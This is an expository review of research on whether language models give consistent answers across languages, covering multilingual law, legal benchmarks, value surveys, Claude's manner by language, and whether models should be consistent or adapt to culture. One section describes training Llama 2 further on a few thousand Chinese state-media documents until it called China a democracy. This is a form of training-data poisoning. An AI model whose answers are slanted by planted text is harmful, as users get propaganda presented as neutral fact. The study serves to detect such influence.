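Two other studies name the place but answer slightly different questions. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compares an English question that states the local context with a translated question that doesn't. This measures how much the language alone fails to convey, but both the language and the stated context change. Mor-Lan and colleagues added a line such as "Locale: Mexico" to their questions and found that some of the remaining errors were American answers. Among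 models that got more than 70% right, the more accurate ones tended to have a larger share of American answers among their errors. Because they also made fewer errors, they didn't necessarily give the American answer more often overall.

Models can also get the law wrong when the prompt names the place. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) gave three models from late 2024 a hundred everyday legal problems in English, each set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models misdescribed the law or gave a wrong reference in 45% of answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some of these errors were small, such as citing the wrong subsection. All 32 answers that cited the tenancy act of New South Wales, Sydney's state, contained an error, compared with 39% of those that cited Australia's national employment act.

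### Ask, state the assumption or compare

Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the location when a question depends on it. If the model has to answer first, they recommend that it state its assumption or briefly cover several countries, though all three options have drawbacks.

Asking the user is safest when a mistake would have serious consequences, such as a missed deadline for challenging a dismissal. But it adds a step, and Wang and Suresh worry that frequent questions would burden newcomers who don't know the terminology. Users may also not know the answer. Someone who lives in France and works remotely for a Dutch company can say where they live, but may need to find out which country's law governs the job. Knowing the country isn't always enough either, as the New South Wales tenancy rules show.

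Stating the assumption is faster than asking where the user lives. "This describes German law; tell me if you live elsewhere" gives most German speakers what they need and warns the rest. It works only if readers notice it, so Wang and Suresh want it at the beginning of the answer. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer requests for information, has a similar scoring rule. If the user's location is unknown, an answer fails if it presents American institutions or rules as universal and passes if it labels them as American. But the rule covers only American defaults, so an answer in Chinese that applied Chinese law without saying so would pass.

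Comparing several countries' laws shows the user that the answer depends on the place, but it makes the answer longer and leaves out most countries. If the model chooses countries the way it did in the tests by Mor-Lan and colleagues, someone in Honduras will read about Spain, Mexico and the United States. Covering several countries instead of one also gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

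For most users, the best default seems to be for the AI to state whose law it is assuming and invite correction, but to ask first when the stakes are high. Stating the assumption also makes consistency easier to measure. If the German answer to the caterer's case is "under German law, probably yes" and the Italian one is "under Italian law, probably no", the answers don't contradict each other, but a test that recorded only yes and no would wrongly count them as a flip.

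## Countries whose laws exist in several languages

Even when a prompt names the governing law, a researcher still has to translate that law's terms, and an inexact translation can change the answer. Switzerland, Canada and the European Union already publish their laws in several languages as equally authentic texts, meaning that all versions have the same legal force.

Under Switzerland's federal Code of Obligations, a landlord must use an official form to end the lease on a flat. If a tenant in Zurich asks a model in German whether an ordinary letter is enough, and a tenant in Geneva asks the same in French, the answer to both should be no. A model that answers no in German and yes in French has made a mistake, and nobody can defend the difference as cultural adaptation, because the same rule binds both landlords. This makes countries with multilingual laws the cleanest place to test cross-lingual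 consistency.

Under the federal Publications Act, Swiss federal law is equally binding in German, French and Italian. The Act does not give the Romansh versions equal force, although Uenal (2026) writes in *Swiss-Bench SBP-002* that they have equal authority. The government also publishes English translations, but only for information, so a model that handled Swiss law mainly through English would be relying on a text with no legal force.

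### How courts reconcile the versions

The best-known rule comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita* (1982), the Court decided that a country's highest courts need not send it a question about the meaning of European law if the answer is obvious and would be equally obvious to the courts of other member states. The Court added that the language versions "are all equally authentic", so interpreting a provision involves comparing them.

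EU law now exists in 24 language versions. In 2021, in a case called Consorzio, the Court of Justice accepted that a national court can't be expected to check them all, though the national court must still take account of any differences it knows about. Van der Jeught (2026), in *The duty to compare language versions of EU law*, concludes that people and companies have a similar duty in practice, because they can't fully trust one version read alone. Schilling (2010), in *Beyond Multilingualism*, says equally authentic versions quite commonly differ in meaning when read separately, and blames both translators' mistakes and politicians' manoeuvres.

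When the language versions of an EU law differ, the European Court of Justice looks at the law's purpose and does not simply follow the majority of versions. In the EMU Tabac case of 1998, British smokers were buying cheap cigarettes from Luxembourg through an agent. They owed no British duty if the law treated the cigarettes as goods they had transported themselves. Most versions left open whether an agent could do the transporting, but the Danish and Greek versions clearly required the buyer to do it. The Court ruled against the smokers and refused to disregard those two versions, saying that a version's weight doesn't depend on how many people speak the language.

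The Swiss Federal Supreme Court doesn't give priority to any language version of a law. If the versions conflict, it adopts the one that best fits the provision's purpose, its history and the rest of the statute. According to *Solving the Unsolvable* (2025), Hong Kong gave the Chinese text of its laws equal status with the English in 1987, ten years before the handover to China. Its courts presume that the two texts mean the same thing and, if they seem not to, adopt the meaning that best reconciles them.

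Canada's rule is more mechanical. The English and French versions of federal laws have equal authority, and judges look for their shared meaning. If E is the set of situations that the English text covers and F the set that the French text covers, then

shared meaning = E ∩ F,

the situations covered by both. When one text is broader than the other, the shared meaning is the narrower text. When one is ambiguous and the other clear, it is the clear one. If the two have nothing in common, judges fall back on the ordinary methods of interpretation. Finally, they check the result against what Parliament intended, which can override it.

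In the second of these situations, having several versions can be an advantage. *Multilingualism and Multijuralism*, an article on EU law, argues that a law is easiest to interpret when it has several authentic versions, because readers can compare how different languages express its meaning. An AI model can benefit only if it uses more than the version in the user's language.

### A case in which the versions diverged

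In *R. v. Daoust* (Supreme Court of Canada, 2004), two men who worked in a second-hand shop in Quebec had bought goods from an undercover police officer who strongly hinted that they were stolen. Prosecutors charged them with laundering the proceeds of crime. The English text of the offence listed acts such as using, sending, transporting and altering the property, and ended with the catch-all "otherwise deals with", which covers buying. The French text had a similar list but no catch-all, and the list did not include buying.

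The French text was narrower, so its meaning was the one the two versions shared. The Court concluded that Parliament's intention didn't require the wider reading and upheld the men's acquittal on the laundering charge. The decision applied in both languages, so a shopkeeper in Toronto who read only the English text would have misunderstood the offence.

If a researcher gives a model the facts of this case in English and in French and asks whether buying the goods was laundering, the answers depend on how the model interprets the law.

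| What the model relies on | Answer in English | Answer in French |
|---|---|---|
| Only the version in the question's language | Yes | No |
| Only the English version | Yes | Yes |
| Only the French version | No | No |
| Both versions, reconciled | No | No |

A model that relied on the English text for every question would be consistent but wrong. A correct answer in both languages does not prove that the model reconciled the texts, because a model that relied only on the French would give the same answer. To separate the last two rows, the test would need cases in which the English text is narrower, such as *Medovarski*, a 2005 immigration case in which the English wording prevailed.

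### What the legal benchmarks measure

Researchers have built several tests from the law of multilingual countries, mostly to measure how much law a model knows.

The largest set of exam questions, *LEXAM* (2025), contains 4,886 questions on Swiss, European and international law from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. GPT-5 did best of the 26 models tested. It scored 62.7% on the multiple-choice questions and averaged 70.2 out of 100 on the open questions, which a panel of three other models graded.

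Models scored higher on the English exams than on the German ones, but each exam exists in only one language, so the two groups of exams have different questions. Models also did better on international law than on Swiss law, and a course taught in English at a Swiss university is more likely to be about international law. The difference in scores between the languages could therefore be mostly due to subject.

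*One Law, Many Languages* (Stern, Vishvaksenan and colleagues, 2023) introduced SCALE, a much larger Swiss collection of court rulings and legislation. Its tasks include predicting the outcome of a case, finding relevant rulings and writing a court's reasoning. The best model averaged only 48.4 out of 100 on a score that weights common and rare categories equally. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the data are still useful. Courts write each ruling in one language, so SCALE also tests each language on different cases.

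The most recent study, published by Uenal in March 2026, tested ten models, including Qwen 3.5 Plus and Claude Sonnet 4, on 395 questions about financial regulation, federal law and auditing, without letting them look anything up. Qwen scored highest, with 38.2% correct. Uenal calls these frontier models, but left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 because of cost and timing. GPT-4o translated the French and Italian questions from German, and Uenal checked the legal terms against the official versions of the laws.

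On average, the models got 32.0% of the Italian questions right, 21.4% of the French and 19.2% of the German. Uenal warns against attributing these differences to language, because the Italian set contains more of the easy tasks. Across all languages, the models got about 71% right on the two easiest tasks (case analysis and legal translation) and about 14% on the rest. As a rough check based on the published figures, the third column below shows the score we would expect in each language if only the mix of tasks mattered.

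| Language | Share of easy tasks | Expected score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 6.7% | 18% | 19.2% |
| French | 16.9% | 23% | 21.4% |
| Italian | 30.9% | 31% | 32.0% |

The mix of tasks accounts for nearly all of the difference, although averages like these can still hide flips.

The study covering the most languages, *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025), includes 15, but only nine in legal tasks. It tests older Gemini models and two small Llama models, partly on official translations of EU laws and judgments. The models sorted the laws by topic, summarised them or extracted key phrases, so the study doesn't show whether they would apply a law the same way in each language.

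The most relevant task was to judge whether clauses in online terms of service were fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled 300 clauses in each of four languages. With a basic instruction, it was right 52% of the time in Polish and 43% to 45% in English, German and Italian. When Ioannou and colleagues told it not to hesitate to choose a strong label, accuracy rose to between 61% and 66%, with English slightly ahead of Polish. The wording of the instruction affected accuracy more than the language did.

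Ioannou and colleagues also ran part of *LEXAM* on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got 74% of the multiple-choice questions right in English and 51% in German. They present this as stronger performance in English, but the English and German questions covered different subjects, which could explain much of the gap. The model occasionally answered open English questions in German, perhaps because they contained German legal terms. They measured how stable Gemini's answers were over 25 runs only on a test of general language understanding.

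Two studies use the same legal questions in several languages, but to test search. *Can AI bridge Switzerland's legal language gap?*, by Schmid and Hürlimann, describes a project at ZHAW, a university of applied sciences in Zurich. A lawyer wrote 26 questions, which the team translated so that each existed in German, French, Italian and English. For each one, a search program had to find the relevant passage among 165,556 rulings of the Federal Supreme Court. The best set-up put the right passage in its top ten results 73% of the time, compared with 19% for a keyword search, which can't match *Mietvertrag* with *bail à loyer*, though both mean a rental contract.

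German and English queries worked better than French and Italian ones. There were only 26 questions, so each is worth about 4 percentage points, and small differences between languages would mean little. The finding still matters for consistency because many AI legal assistants search for documents before they answer. If a French query misses a ruling that the German query finds, the answers may differ even if the model reads both languages equally well.

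For Belgium, *Bilingual BSARD* (Lotfi, Banar and colleagues, 2024) pairs French and Dutch versions of the same legal questions and of the statutes that answer them. Here too, the programs had to find the right article, not apply it.

Equal accuracy, like equal yes-rates, does not rule out flips. If a model answers the same yes/no questions in German and French and gets 70% right in each language, its flip rate could be anywhere from zero to 60%. A flip rate cannot be calculated when the questions differ between languages, as in *LEXAM* and SCALE.

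### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested a model on the same legal questions in each official language of Switzerland, the European Union or Canada and reported how often its answers changed.

Some studies come close to testing whether models judge the law consistently across a country's official languages. Barmettler used official Swiss texts in four languages, but asked the models how they would vote. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) includes one instruction for a court assistant in German, French, Italian and English, but the assistant does work such as translating and summarising documents. In Canada, *Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers* (2024) describes asking ChatGPT in English and French how to open a bank account. ChatGPT gave ten steps in English and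 eight in French, and about half of them matched. This was a single practical question, and both lists may have been adequate.

*Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) has the widest coverage of EU languages. GPT-4o classified the contents of privacy policies that had been machine-translated into all 24, and its scores varied by only about three points between languages. However, recognising what a policy says about personal data is easier than deciding whether the policy is lawful, and the study compares scores rather than individual answers.

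Alrajeh asked the same legal questions in English and Arabic, including questions about the GDPR. The GDPR is equally authentic in all 24 EU languages, but it has no official Arabic version. The models invented answers to trick questions at similar rates in English (30%) and Arabic (31%).

### Building the test from official texts

Most of the material for a proper test already exists. *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025), a collection made for testing translation, matches the German, French and Italian texts of Swiss federal laws by article and paragraph, and records the date on which each version applied. A lawyer could choose 400 provisions with a clear effect and write a short case for each, such as one about a landlord who ends a lease by letter. Each question would name the Swiss law and the date, so that the model doesn't answer a question in German under the law of Germany.

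Somebody would still have to translate the cases. The official texts supply the legal terms, but a translator could alter the facts. Testing models on two independent translations in each language would show how much this affects their answers. Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran a similar check, comparing the official Spanish and French versions of their political questionnaire with machine translations. The models' answers to the two versions nearly always correlated at 0.93 to 0.97. But one model's shift on economic questions between English and Spanish was almost a third smaller with the machine translation and no longer statistically robust.

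The model would answer each question several times in each language, to measure how much its answers vary when the language stays the same. It would do this under four conditions that help to locate the cause of any flips in its answers.

| What the model receives | What remaining flips would suggest |
|---|---|
| The question and the name of the law | Any cause, including uneven knowledge of the law |
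| The provision in the question's language as well | Differences in reading or applying the law, or between the official versions |
| The provision in all three official languages | Differences in reading or applying the law |
| The provision with one detail changed in every version, such as a 30-day deadline that becomes 40 | Reliance on memory in some languages |

*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a control like the second condition for questions on Bangladeshi law. Five of six small models improved by 14.7 to 19.3 percentage points when given the governing provision. If Swiss results were similar and the flip rate fell when the model had the text, uneven knowledge would be a likely cause of the inconsistency.

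The answers should be hard to guess. Two random guesses match half the time on a yes/no question but only 3% of the time among 32 options. In *LEXAM*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 69% with four options to 36% with 32, which suggests that short lists of options inflate scores. Lucky guesses are also unlikely on questions that ask for a date or an amount, because there are so many possible answers.

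The score should also distinguish three outcomes: the same correct answer in both languages, the same wrong answer, and different answers. A flip rate does not distinguish the first two. If the true flip rate is 10%, an estimate from 400 questions would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 6 points for a set of 26 questions like ZHAW's.

A second, smaller set would contain provisions whose versions diverge. The EU regularly publishes notices that correct a mistake in only some of the language versions of a law. These are a better source than famous court cases alone, because a model may have memorized how the cases were decided. If the researcher gives the model the uncorrected texts, it has to identify the version that differs from the others and work out which reading fits the law's purpose.

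### Weak points of the test

Laws are among the most widely translated texts, and a model has probably seen many of them in every official language during training. Its agreement across languages about laws may therefore overstate its consistency on other subjects, especially in small languages such as Maltese, which has a great deal of EU legislation for a language with about half a million speakers. In a test by Ioannou and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 3.79 out of 5 for extracting key phrases from EU judgments in Maltese and 3.77 in English. That could reflect good Maltese in general or familiarity with this kind of text. Changing a detail in a provision shows whether the model is reading it, but the style of the text is still familiar.

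Regional differences in legal practice make it harder to write an answer key. Swiss federal law requires an official form everywhere when a landlord ends the lease on a flat, but it leaves the dates on which a lease can end largely to local custom, so a question about dates can have different correct answers in Geneva and Zurich. Courts can differ too. Cantonal courts calculated child maintenance in different ways until the Federal Supreme Court imposed a single method in 2020. If a model has learned French-speaking courts' habits from French text and German-speaking courts' habits from German text, its answers in the two languages may differ for a good reason. The test should name the canton or keep to points that the highest court has settled.

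In Canada, legal concepts differ as well as languages. Quebec's private law follows the civil-law tradition, which grew out of Roman law and relies on codes, while the other provinces follow the common law. Federal drafters sometimes put a term from each tradition side by side in both the English and French versions of a law. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) describes the resulting confusion, including courts that applied common-law definitions where the civil law governs. A French-language question about property under a federal law might need the civil-law answer, but only if the property is in Quebec, so a French speaker asking about property in Ontario should get the same answer as an English speaker.

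The case law is also uneven across languages. SCALE contains about 320,000 Swiss rulings in German, 247,000 in French and 71,000 in Italian. The gap is wider among the Federal Supreme Court's leading decisions, with about 14,000 in German, 6,000 in French and 1,000 in Italian. Much of Hong Kong's case law exists only in English. If a model uses mainly what it learned in the language of the question, German-speaking users are more likely than Italian-speaking users to benefit from rulings that explain a Swiss statute, even though its text may look equally clear in both languages.

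A ruling written in German binds a court in Italian-speaking Lugano as much as one in Zurich, so an Italian answer that ignores it is wrong. But the ruling's language affects what researchers can conclude about a model whose answer changes between languages. To test whether the model reasons differently in Italian, they should supply the relevant rulings in their original language along with the provision. To test whether people in Lugano get worse legal answers, they should leave the rulings out, because a user who asks a chatbot for help is unlikely to have found the German ruling first.

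## Cultural adaptation or error

A Swiss landlord's notice has the same validity in every official language, because one rule covers the whole country. Few moral questions have such a rule. Suppose a model tells someone writing in Hindi that a man should ask his parents before he marries, and tells someone writing in English that he needn't. The model may have learned a real difference between two groups of people, or it may be worse at Hindi. One pair of answers can't show which, but the two causes would produce different patterns over many questions.

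### What each explanation predicts

If a model is adapting to culture, its answers in a language should shift towards the views of that language's speakers, and only on questions where those views differ from other people's. If it is making errors, its answers should shift most in the languages it handles worst, and the shifts should not match any community's views.

A third possibility is that the model is repeating a government's official line. Governments can control what people publish, and the text available in a language, from which the model learned, is not a fair sample of what its speakers think.

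| | Cultural adaptation | Error | Slanted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the shift | Towards the speakers' views | Towards no particular community | Towards the position of those who control the text |
| Where shifts are largest | Questions on which the speakers differ from others | Languages the model knows least | Subjects under control, in countries with tight control |
| Questions on which everyone agrees | Little or no shift | Shifts as on any other question | Little or no shift, unless the subject is under control |

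The predictions overlap in places. A model that answers at random in a language it handles poorly will look well adapted to a public that is evenly split, which was a problem in the self-driving car studies. Those studies and the later work on everyday dilemmas gave little evidence that prompting a model in a language moves its answers towards those of the language's speakers. Value surveys allow a broader test because they cover many more countries and subjects.

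### Tests against value surveys

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, used 13 questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, two programmes that survey people in many countries about their beliefs. Each question asks how justifiable an action such as divorce or cheating on taxes is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, each question ten times in each survey language, using the surveys' own wording. They then built a profile for each country by combining the model's answers in proportion to the languages of that country's survey interviews. Switzerland's profile is 70% German answers, 25% French and 5% Italian.

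The model's answers varied with the language but did not reproduce the differences between countries. They matched the surveys best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Differences between rich Western democracies and the rest of the world were smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys, while differences within each group were mostly the same or slightly larger.

The results by subject are nearly the opposite of what cultural adaptation would produce. Populations differ widely on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, but the model's answers on these subjects clustered around values typical of Western countries. Populations largely agree in rejecting political violence, but the model's answers on it varied. The answers were stable only on bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging and false benefit claims, which the model condemned in nearly every language,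 and more harshly than people do.

Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves by describing the model as more restrictive on abortion and similar issues than people outside the West while also placing its answers near Western levels, which are more accepting. If its answers were near Western levels, the model should have been more permissive than people outside the West. Either way, it didn't follow local opinion. The study also measures attitudes to political violence with a single question, and its translations may bring to mind anything from a scuffle at a march to a bombing.

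Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, ran a similar test on more recent models, with 101 questions from the World Values Survey, seven languages and 13 countries. They took each model's English answer, B, as the baseline and compared it with the answer in another language, R, and with the distribution of human answers, H. With d as a distance between 0 and 1,

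shift = d(R, B)

alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

Suppose a question has four options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", each a third of the scale apart, and all Hindi speakers choose "disagree". If the model answers "strongly agree" in English and "agree" in Hindi, its shift is 1/3. Its alignment is also 1/3, because the whole shift was toward the Hindi speakers' answer. Alignment cannot exceed the shift, and it is negative when the model's answer moves away from the speakers' answer.

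Besides changing only the language, they tried stating the user's country and asking the model to predict how a person from that country would answer.

| Model | Shift, language only | Alignment, language only | Alignment, user's country stated | Alignment, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
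| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language moved the answers by more than a tenth of the scale, and for three of the four models it moved them slightly further from the speakers' views. Random changes would have roughly this effect, since a random step away from a reasonable answer usually makes it worse. The 21,008 responses work out to one per combination of question, country, prompt and model, so part of the shift may be noise. But noise can't hide a strong movement towards the speakers' views, because it averages out over so many questions.

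The last column shows that the models, especially GPT-5.4 and Gemini, had some idea of what people in these countries think, since their answers reflected it when the prompt asked for a prediction. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and smallest on trust in institutions and democracy. So ignorance of local opinion can't fully explain why changing the language alone failed to move the answers in the right direction.

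The evidence for the error account is also mixed. If a poor command of the language caused the mismatch, models with better Danish should come closer to Danish opinion. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this for Danish, Dutch, Portuguese and English in *Multilingual != Multicultural*. They asked models from 2024 or earlier to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, then compared the share in favour with survey data. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills matched local opinion better. OpenAI's models showed no such relationship outside English, and sometimes showed the reverse. A model's consistency when asked again predicted its match with local opinion better than its language skills did.

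The survey results are consistent with a model whose answers lean Western by default and vary erratically when the language changes. This variation could come from weak language skills, the wording of translations or random noise, but little of it looks like cultural adaptation.

### How Claude's manner changes

Surveys require a model to pick a number, which few users ask it to do. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, instead examines a sample of 309,815 real conversations in which the user gave Claude a subjective task, such as commenting on a plan. The sample includes roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

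Anthropic's researchers began with 3,307 values that an earlier study had identified in Claude's responses, and grouped them by hand into 339. Claude then labelled each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. A statistical technique looked for values that tend to occur together and compressed the labels into four axes:

- deference (accommodating what the user wants) against caution (guarding against harm)
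- warmth (encouragement and positive framing) against rigor (accuracy and precision)
- depth (nuance and explanation) against brevity
- candor (openness about uncertainty) against execution (a polished, confident result)

The four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations in the values that Claude expressed. This is not the share of variation that language explains. The expressed values could also differ between languages in ways the axes don't capture.

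After the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and towards rigor in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English, and it leaned towards candor in Dutch and execution in Indonesian. Languages differed most in how far Claude favored warmth over rigor and candor over execution. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different ideas of how good it is.

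These results are more about the manner of an answer than its verdict, though the two are hard to separate in feedback on a business plan. They also don't show whether the differences are adaptation or error. Russian conversation has a reputation for directness, which would support adaptation, but models see far more Russian text than Hindi text, which would support error. Nobody compared Claude's manner with that of Hindi or Russian speakers. Some of the warmth in the Hindi answers could also come from grammar, because Claude labelled the answers with polite language as one sign of warmth, and Hindi has polite forms of address that English lacks.

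Anthropic names conversational norms and uneven training data as possible causes of the differences between languages, and says it isn't yet sure "how much of this variation is desirable". Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, doesn't specify how those values should vary by language. The company proposes to find out by consulting speakers of each language.

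### Answers shaped by state media

The best evidence for the slanted-text explanation is *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). Its main case is China, where the government scripts some news articles and requires newspapers to run them. The researchers looked for such text in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64%) closely matched state-coordinated media, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the match rate reached 24%.

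They then trained Llama 2 13B further on such text to test whether it could change the model's answers. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's in nearly 80% of comparisons. Scripted news had a stronger effect than other state media, which had a stronger effect than ordinary Chinese web text. In an example from Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the model was asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. It said yes before the extra training and called the country a democracy afterwards. The researchers warn that a model gives extra weight to whatever it learned last, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect.

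Commercial models showed the same pattern without any extra training. Annotators compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75.3% of comparisons about China. For questions about other subjects, the difference was no larger than expected by chance. This counts against the idea that the model is simply more positive in Chinese and fits the prediction that slanted text affects answers about the subjects under control.

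Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. In countries with less press freedom, models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English, and there was little difference where the press was free. The models in the paper are old, but the researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-5.5 with 38 countries and got the same result. The cross-country pattern is a correlation, and if English text is unusually harsh about governments in countries with less press freedom, that would also widen the gap. The convincing evidence that training text is a cause comes from the experiment with Llama.

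A match with local opinion surveys is not enough to show that a model's answer is a justified adaptation, especially on a question with a factual component. Surveys in China usually find high confidence in the national government, so a model that repeats official praise in Chinese would score well on alignment with Chinese speakers. But the model and the respondents might agree because the same newspapers influenced both, or because some respondents were careful about what they told the interviewer.

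### What a model should do

The case for giving the same answer in every language is easiest to make in medicine. A dangerous drug combination is just as dangerous for a patient who asks about it in Hindi, and most people who build multilingual medical tests count any answer that differs from the reference as an error. On moral questions, the argument is that people in the same situation deserve the same advice. Adapting answers to a culture also favours a community's majority over its dissenters. For example, someone who asks in their family's language whether they may refuse a marriage would get the family's opinion.

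The weakness of this position is that somebody has to choose the one answer. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that test builders usually translate an existing exam and keep its answers, so Spanish doctors' answers become the standard in several languages and English ones become the standard in Japanese. If models default to Western positions, as the survey results suggest, making their answers the same in every language would probably spread those positions. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) names "cultural erasure" in its subtitle as the harm to weigh against the benefits of bringing languages closer together inside a model.

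Supporters of adapting answers to local context point out that good advice depends on where a person lives. Bui and colleagues note that even for osteoporosis, American guidelines estimate fracture risk with a tool that uses about ten variables, while guidelines in German-speaking countries use one with about fifty more. They also describe a chatbot that gave Indian women advice on diet and reproductive health. Its dietary advice lost marks on a test built on Western norms because the advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

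Separating the facts of a situation from the standard used to judge it narrows much of this dispute. Which fish a woman can buy and how much a closed bedroom door will offend a mother-in-law are both facts, and someone who wants one standard for everybody can still accept different advice when such facts differ. The remaining disagreement is about whether a community's norms also help decide what is right. People who think they do will want a model to say that a son owes his parents more in one place than in another, while those who don't will want it to say only that his parents will expect more.

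A model could also report the disagreement instead of taking a side. In every language, it would say that many people think a son should ask his parents and many others disagree, and it would explain both views. This keeps its answers consistent without imposing one community's view on another. But it is a poor response to questions that aren't open to reasonable dispute, such as whether bribery is wrong, even if surveys found disagreement. A user who needs a decision may also find it useless.

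Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, judge answers by a standard that depends on the type of issue. Their benchmark has 4,750 questions with answers in 14 languages, and native speakers first decide whether each issue is a matter of consensus or pluralism. On a consensus issue, such as one with a settled legal or scientific basis, a good answer takes a firm stand and doesn't excuse misconduct. On a pluralism issue, a good answer respects local law and sensitivities, includes every major viewpoint and doesn't push one side.

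It can be hard to decide which issues are broadly settled in the local context and which call for balance. Ten leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged answers against detailed criteria and agreed with the human labels 74% to 83% of the time. In the languages and subjects where GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worst, they often required balance on topics that were broadly settled locally. Accuracy also varied by language. Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 73% in English and 91% in Thai. Because the questions came from different websites in each language, these gaps are weak evidence that a model would judge the same answer differently in Thai than in English.

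### What professionals prefer

Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States: 170 in medicine, 121 in language technology and 57 in anthropology. Respondents chose whether answers to medical questions should follow current science regardless of the language used, or reflect the medical approaches that prevail in that language's culture.

Most anthropologists chose adaptation, and only 19% wanted the same answer in every language. The other two professions were divided, with 61% of language technologists and 54% of medical professionals favouring consistency. Among medical professionals, support for consistency was 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States, and only the German figure was clearly different from an even split.

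The questionnaire also had an "other" option and room for comments, but the researchers assigned each "other" answer to one of the two positions where they could and excluded the rest. The percentages therefore don't show how many respondents would have preferred an answer that reports the disagreement, or whether supporters of adaptation wanted to change the medical content or only the way a doctor explains it. No patients took part, and all three countries are rich. Bui and colleagues add that nobody has tested whether consistent or adapted answers lead users to better decisions, which would be more informative than asking people which they prefer.

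They also asked 11 open models the question, instructing each to answer as a member of one of the professions. The models overestimated support for consistency among medical professionals (84%, against 54% in the survey) and language technologists (80%, against 61%). Their answers also depended on the language of the question. As medical professionals, they chose consistency 84% of the time in English, 79% in Spanish and 69% in German, although German medical professionals favoured it most in the survey.

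### A language is not a culture

The second option in that survey assumes that each language is tied to a particular culture, but countries that share a language can differ in their health systems and beliefs as much as in their laws. Bui and colleagues raise this objection themselves. A medical question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.

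In the profiles that Vicario and colleagues built, the model's answers are identical by construction for twelve places, from Mexico to Argentina, because all the survey interviews there were in Spanish. However much people in these places differ, a model that has only the language to go on can at most match the average Spanish speaker.

The question of whose norms a model should follow matters most in English, because English gives the least information about the user. In Kenya, 86% of the survey interviews were in English, and in Nigeria 55%. A model that fitted its English answers to American or British opinion would give those same answers to Kenyans and Nigerians. The debate about adaptation usually concerns Hindi or Arabic, but anyone who thinks a model should follow its users' norms also has to say which users' norms it should follow in English.

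Stating the user's country in the prompt had little effect on the four models Wedgwood and colleagues tested. They moved by at most 0.038 towards that country's views, and Qwen moved slightly away. A country is also only a rough guide to a person's values. If 62% of Indians think that a son should ask his parents before he marries, a model that tells every Indian user so will give the other 38% an answer they reject. Users could tell the model what they believe, which would be better evidence of their values than the language they write in.

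## What agreement between languages can and cannot show

The Swiss tenant's question about the landlord's letter has the same right answer in every language. If a model's German and French answers differ, at least one of them is therefore wrong, but matching answers may both be right or both be wrong.

### What a disagreement proves

On a yes/no question of this kind, exactly one of two conflicting answers is wrong. Let e₁ and e₂ be the model's error rates in two languages, d its flip rate, and b the share of questions it gets wrong in both. A question it gets wrong in one language adds one error and one flip. A question it gets wrong in both adds two errors and no flip. So

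e₁ + e₂ = d + 2b

If each story has one right verdict, then whenever a model's verdicts differ between two languages, at least one of them is wrong. Its average error rate across the two languages is therefore at least half the rate at which its verdicts differ. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its verdict between English and Chinese on 15.6% of the Reddit stories, so under that assumption its average error rate would be at least 7.8%.

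The noise floor doesn't weaken this conclusion. It matters for deciding whether language caused the flips, but a model that contradicts itself at random is still wrong once per contradiction. The bound doesn't show which language has the errors, though, and they could all be in one. Bui and colleagues point out a similar problem in research on medical models, where it remains open which language's answer is best, if any, when a model's answers differ.

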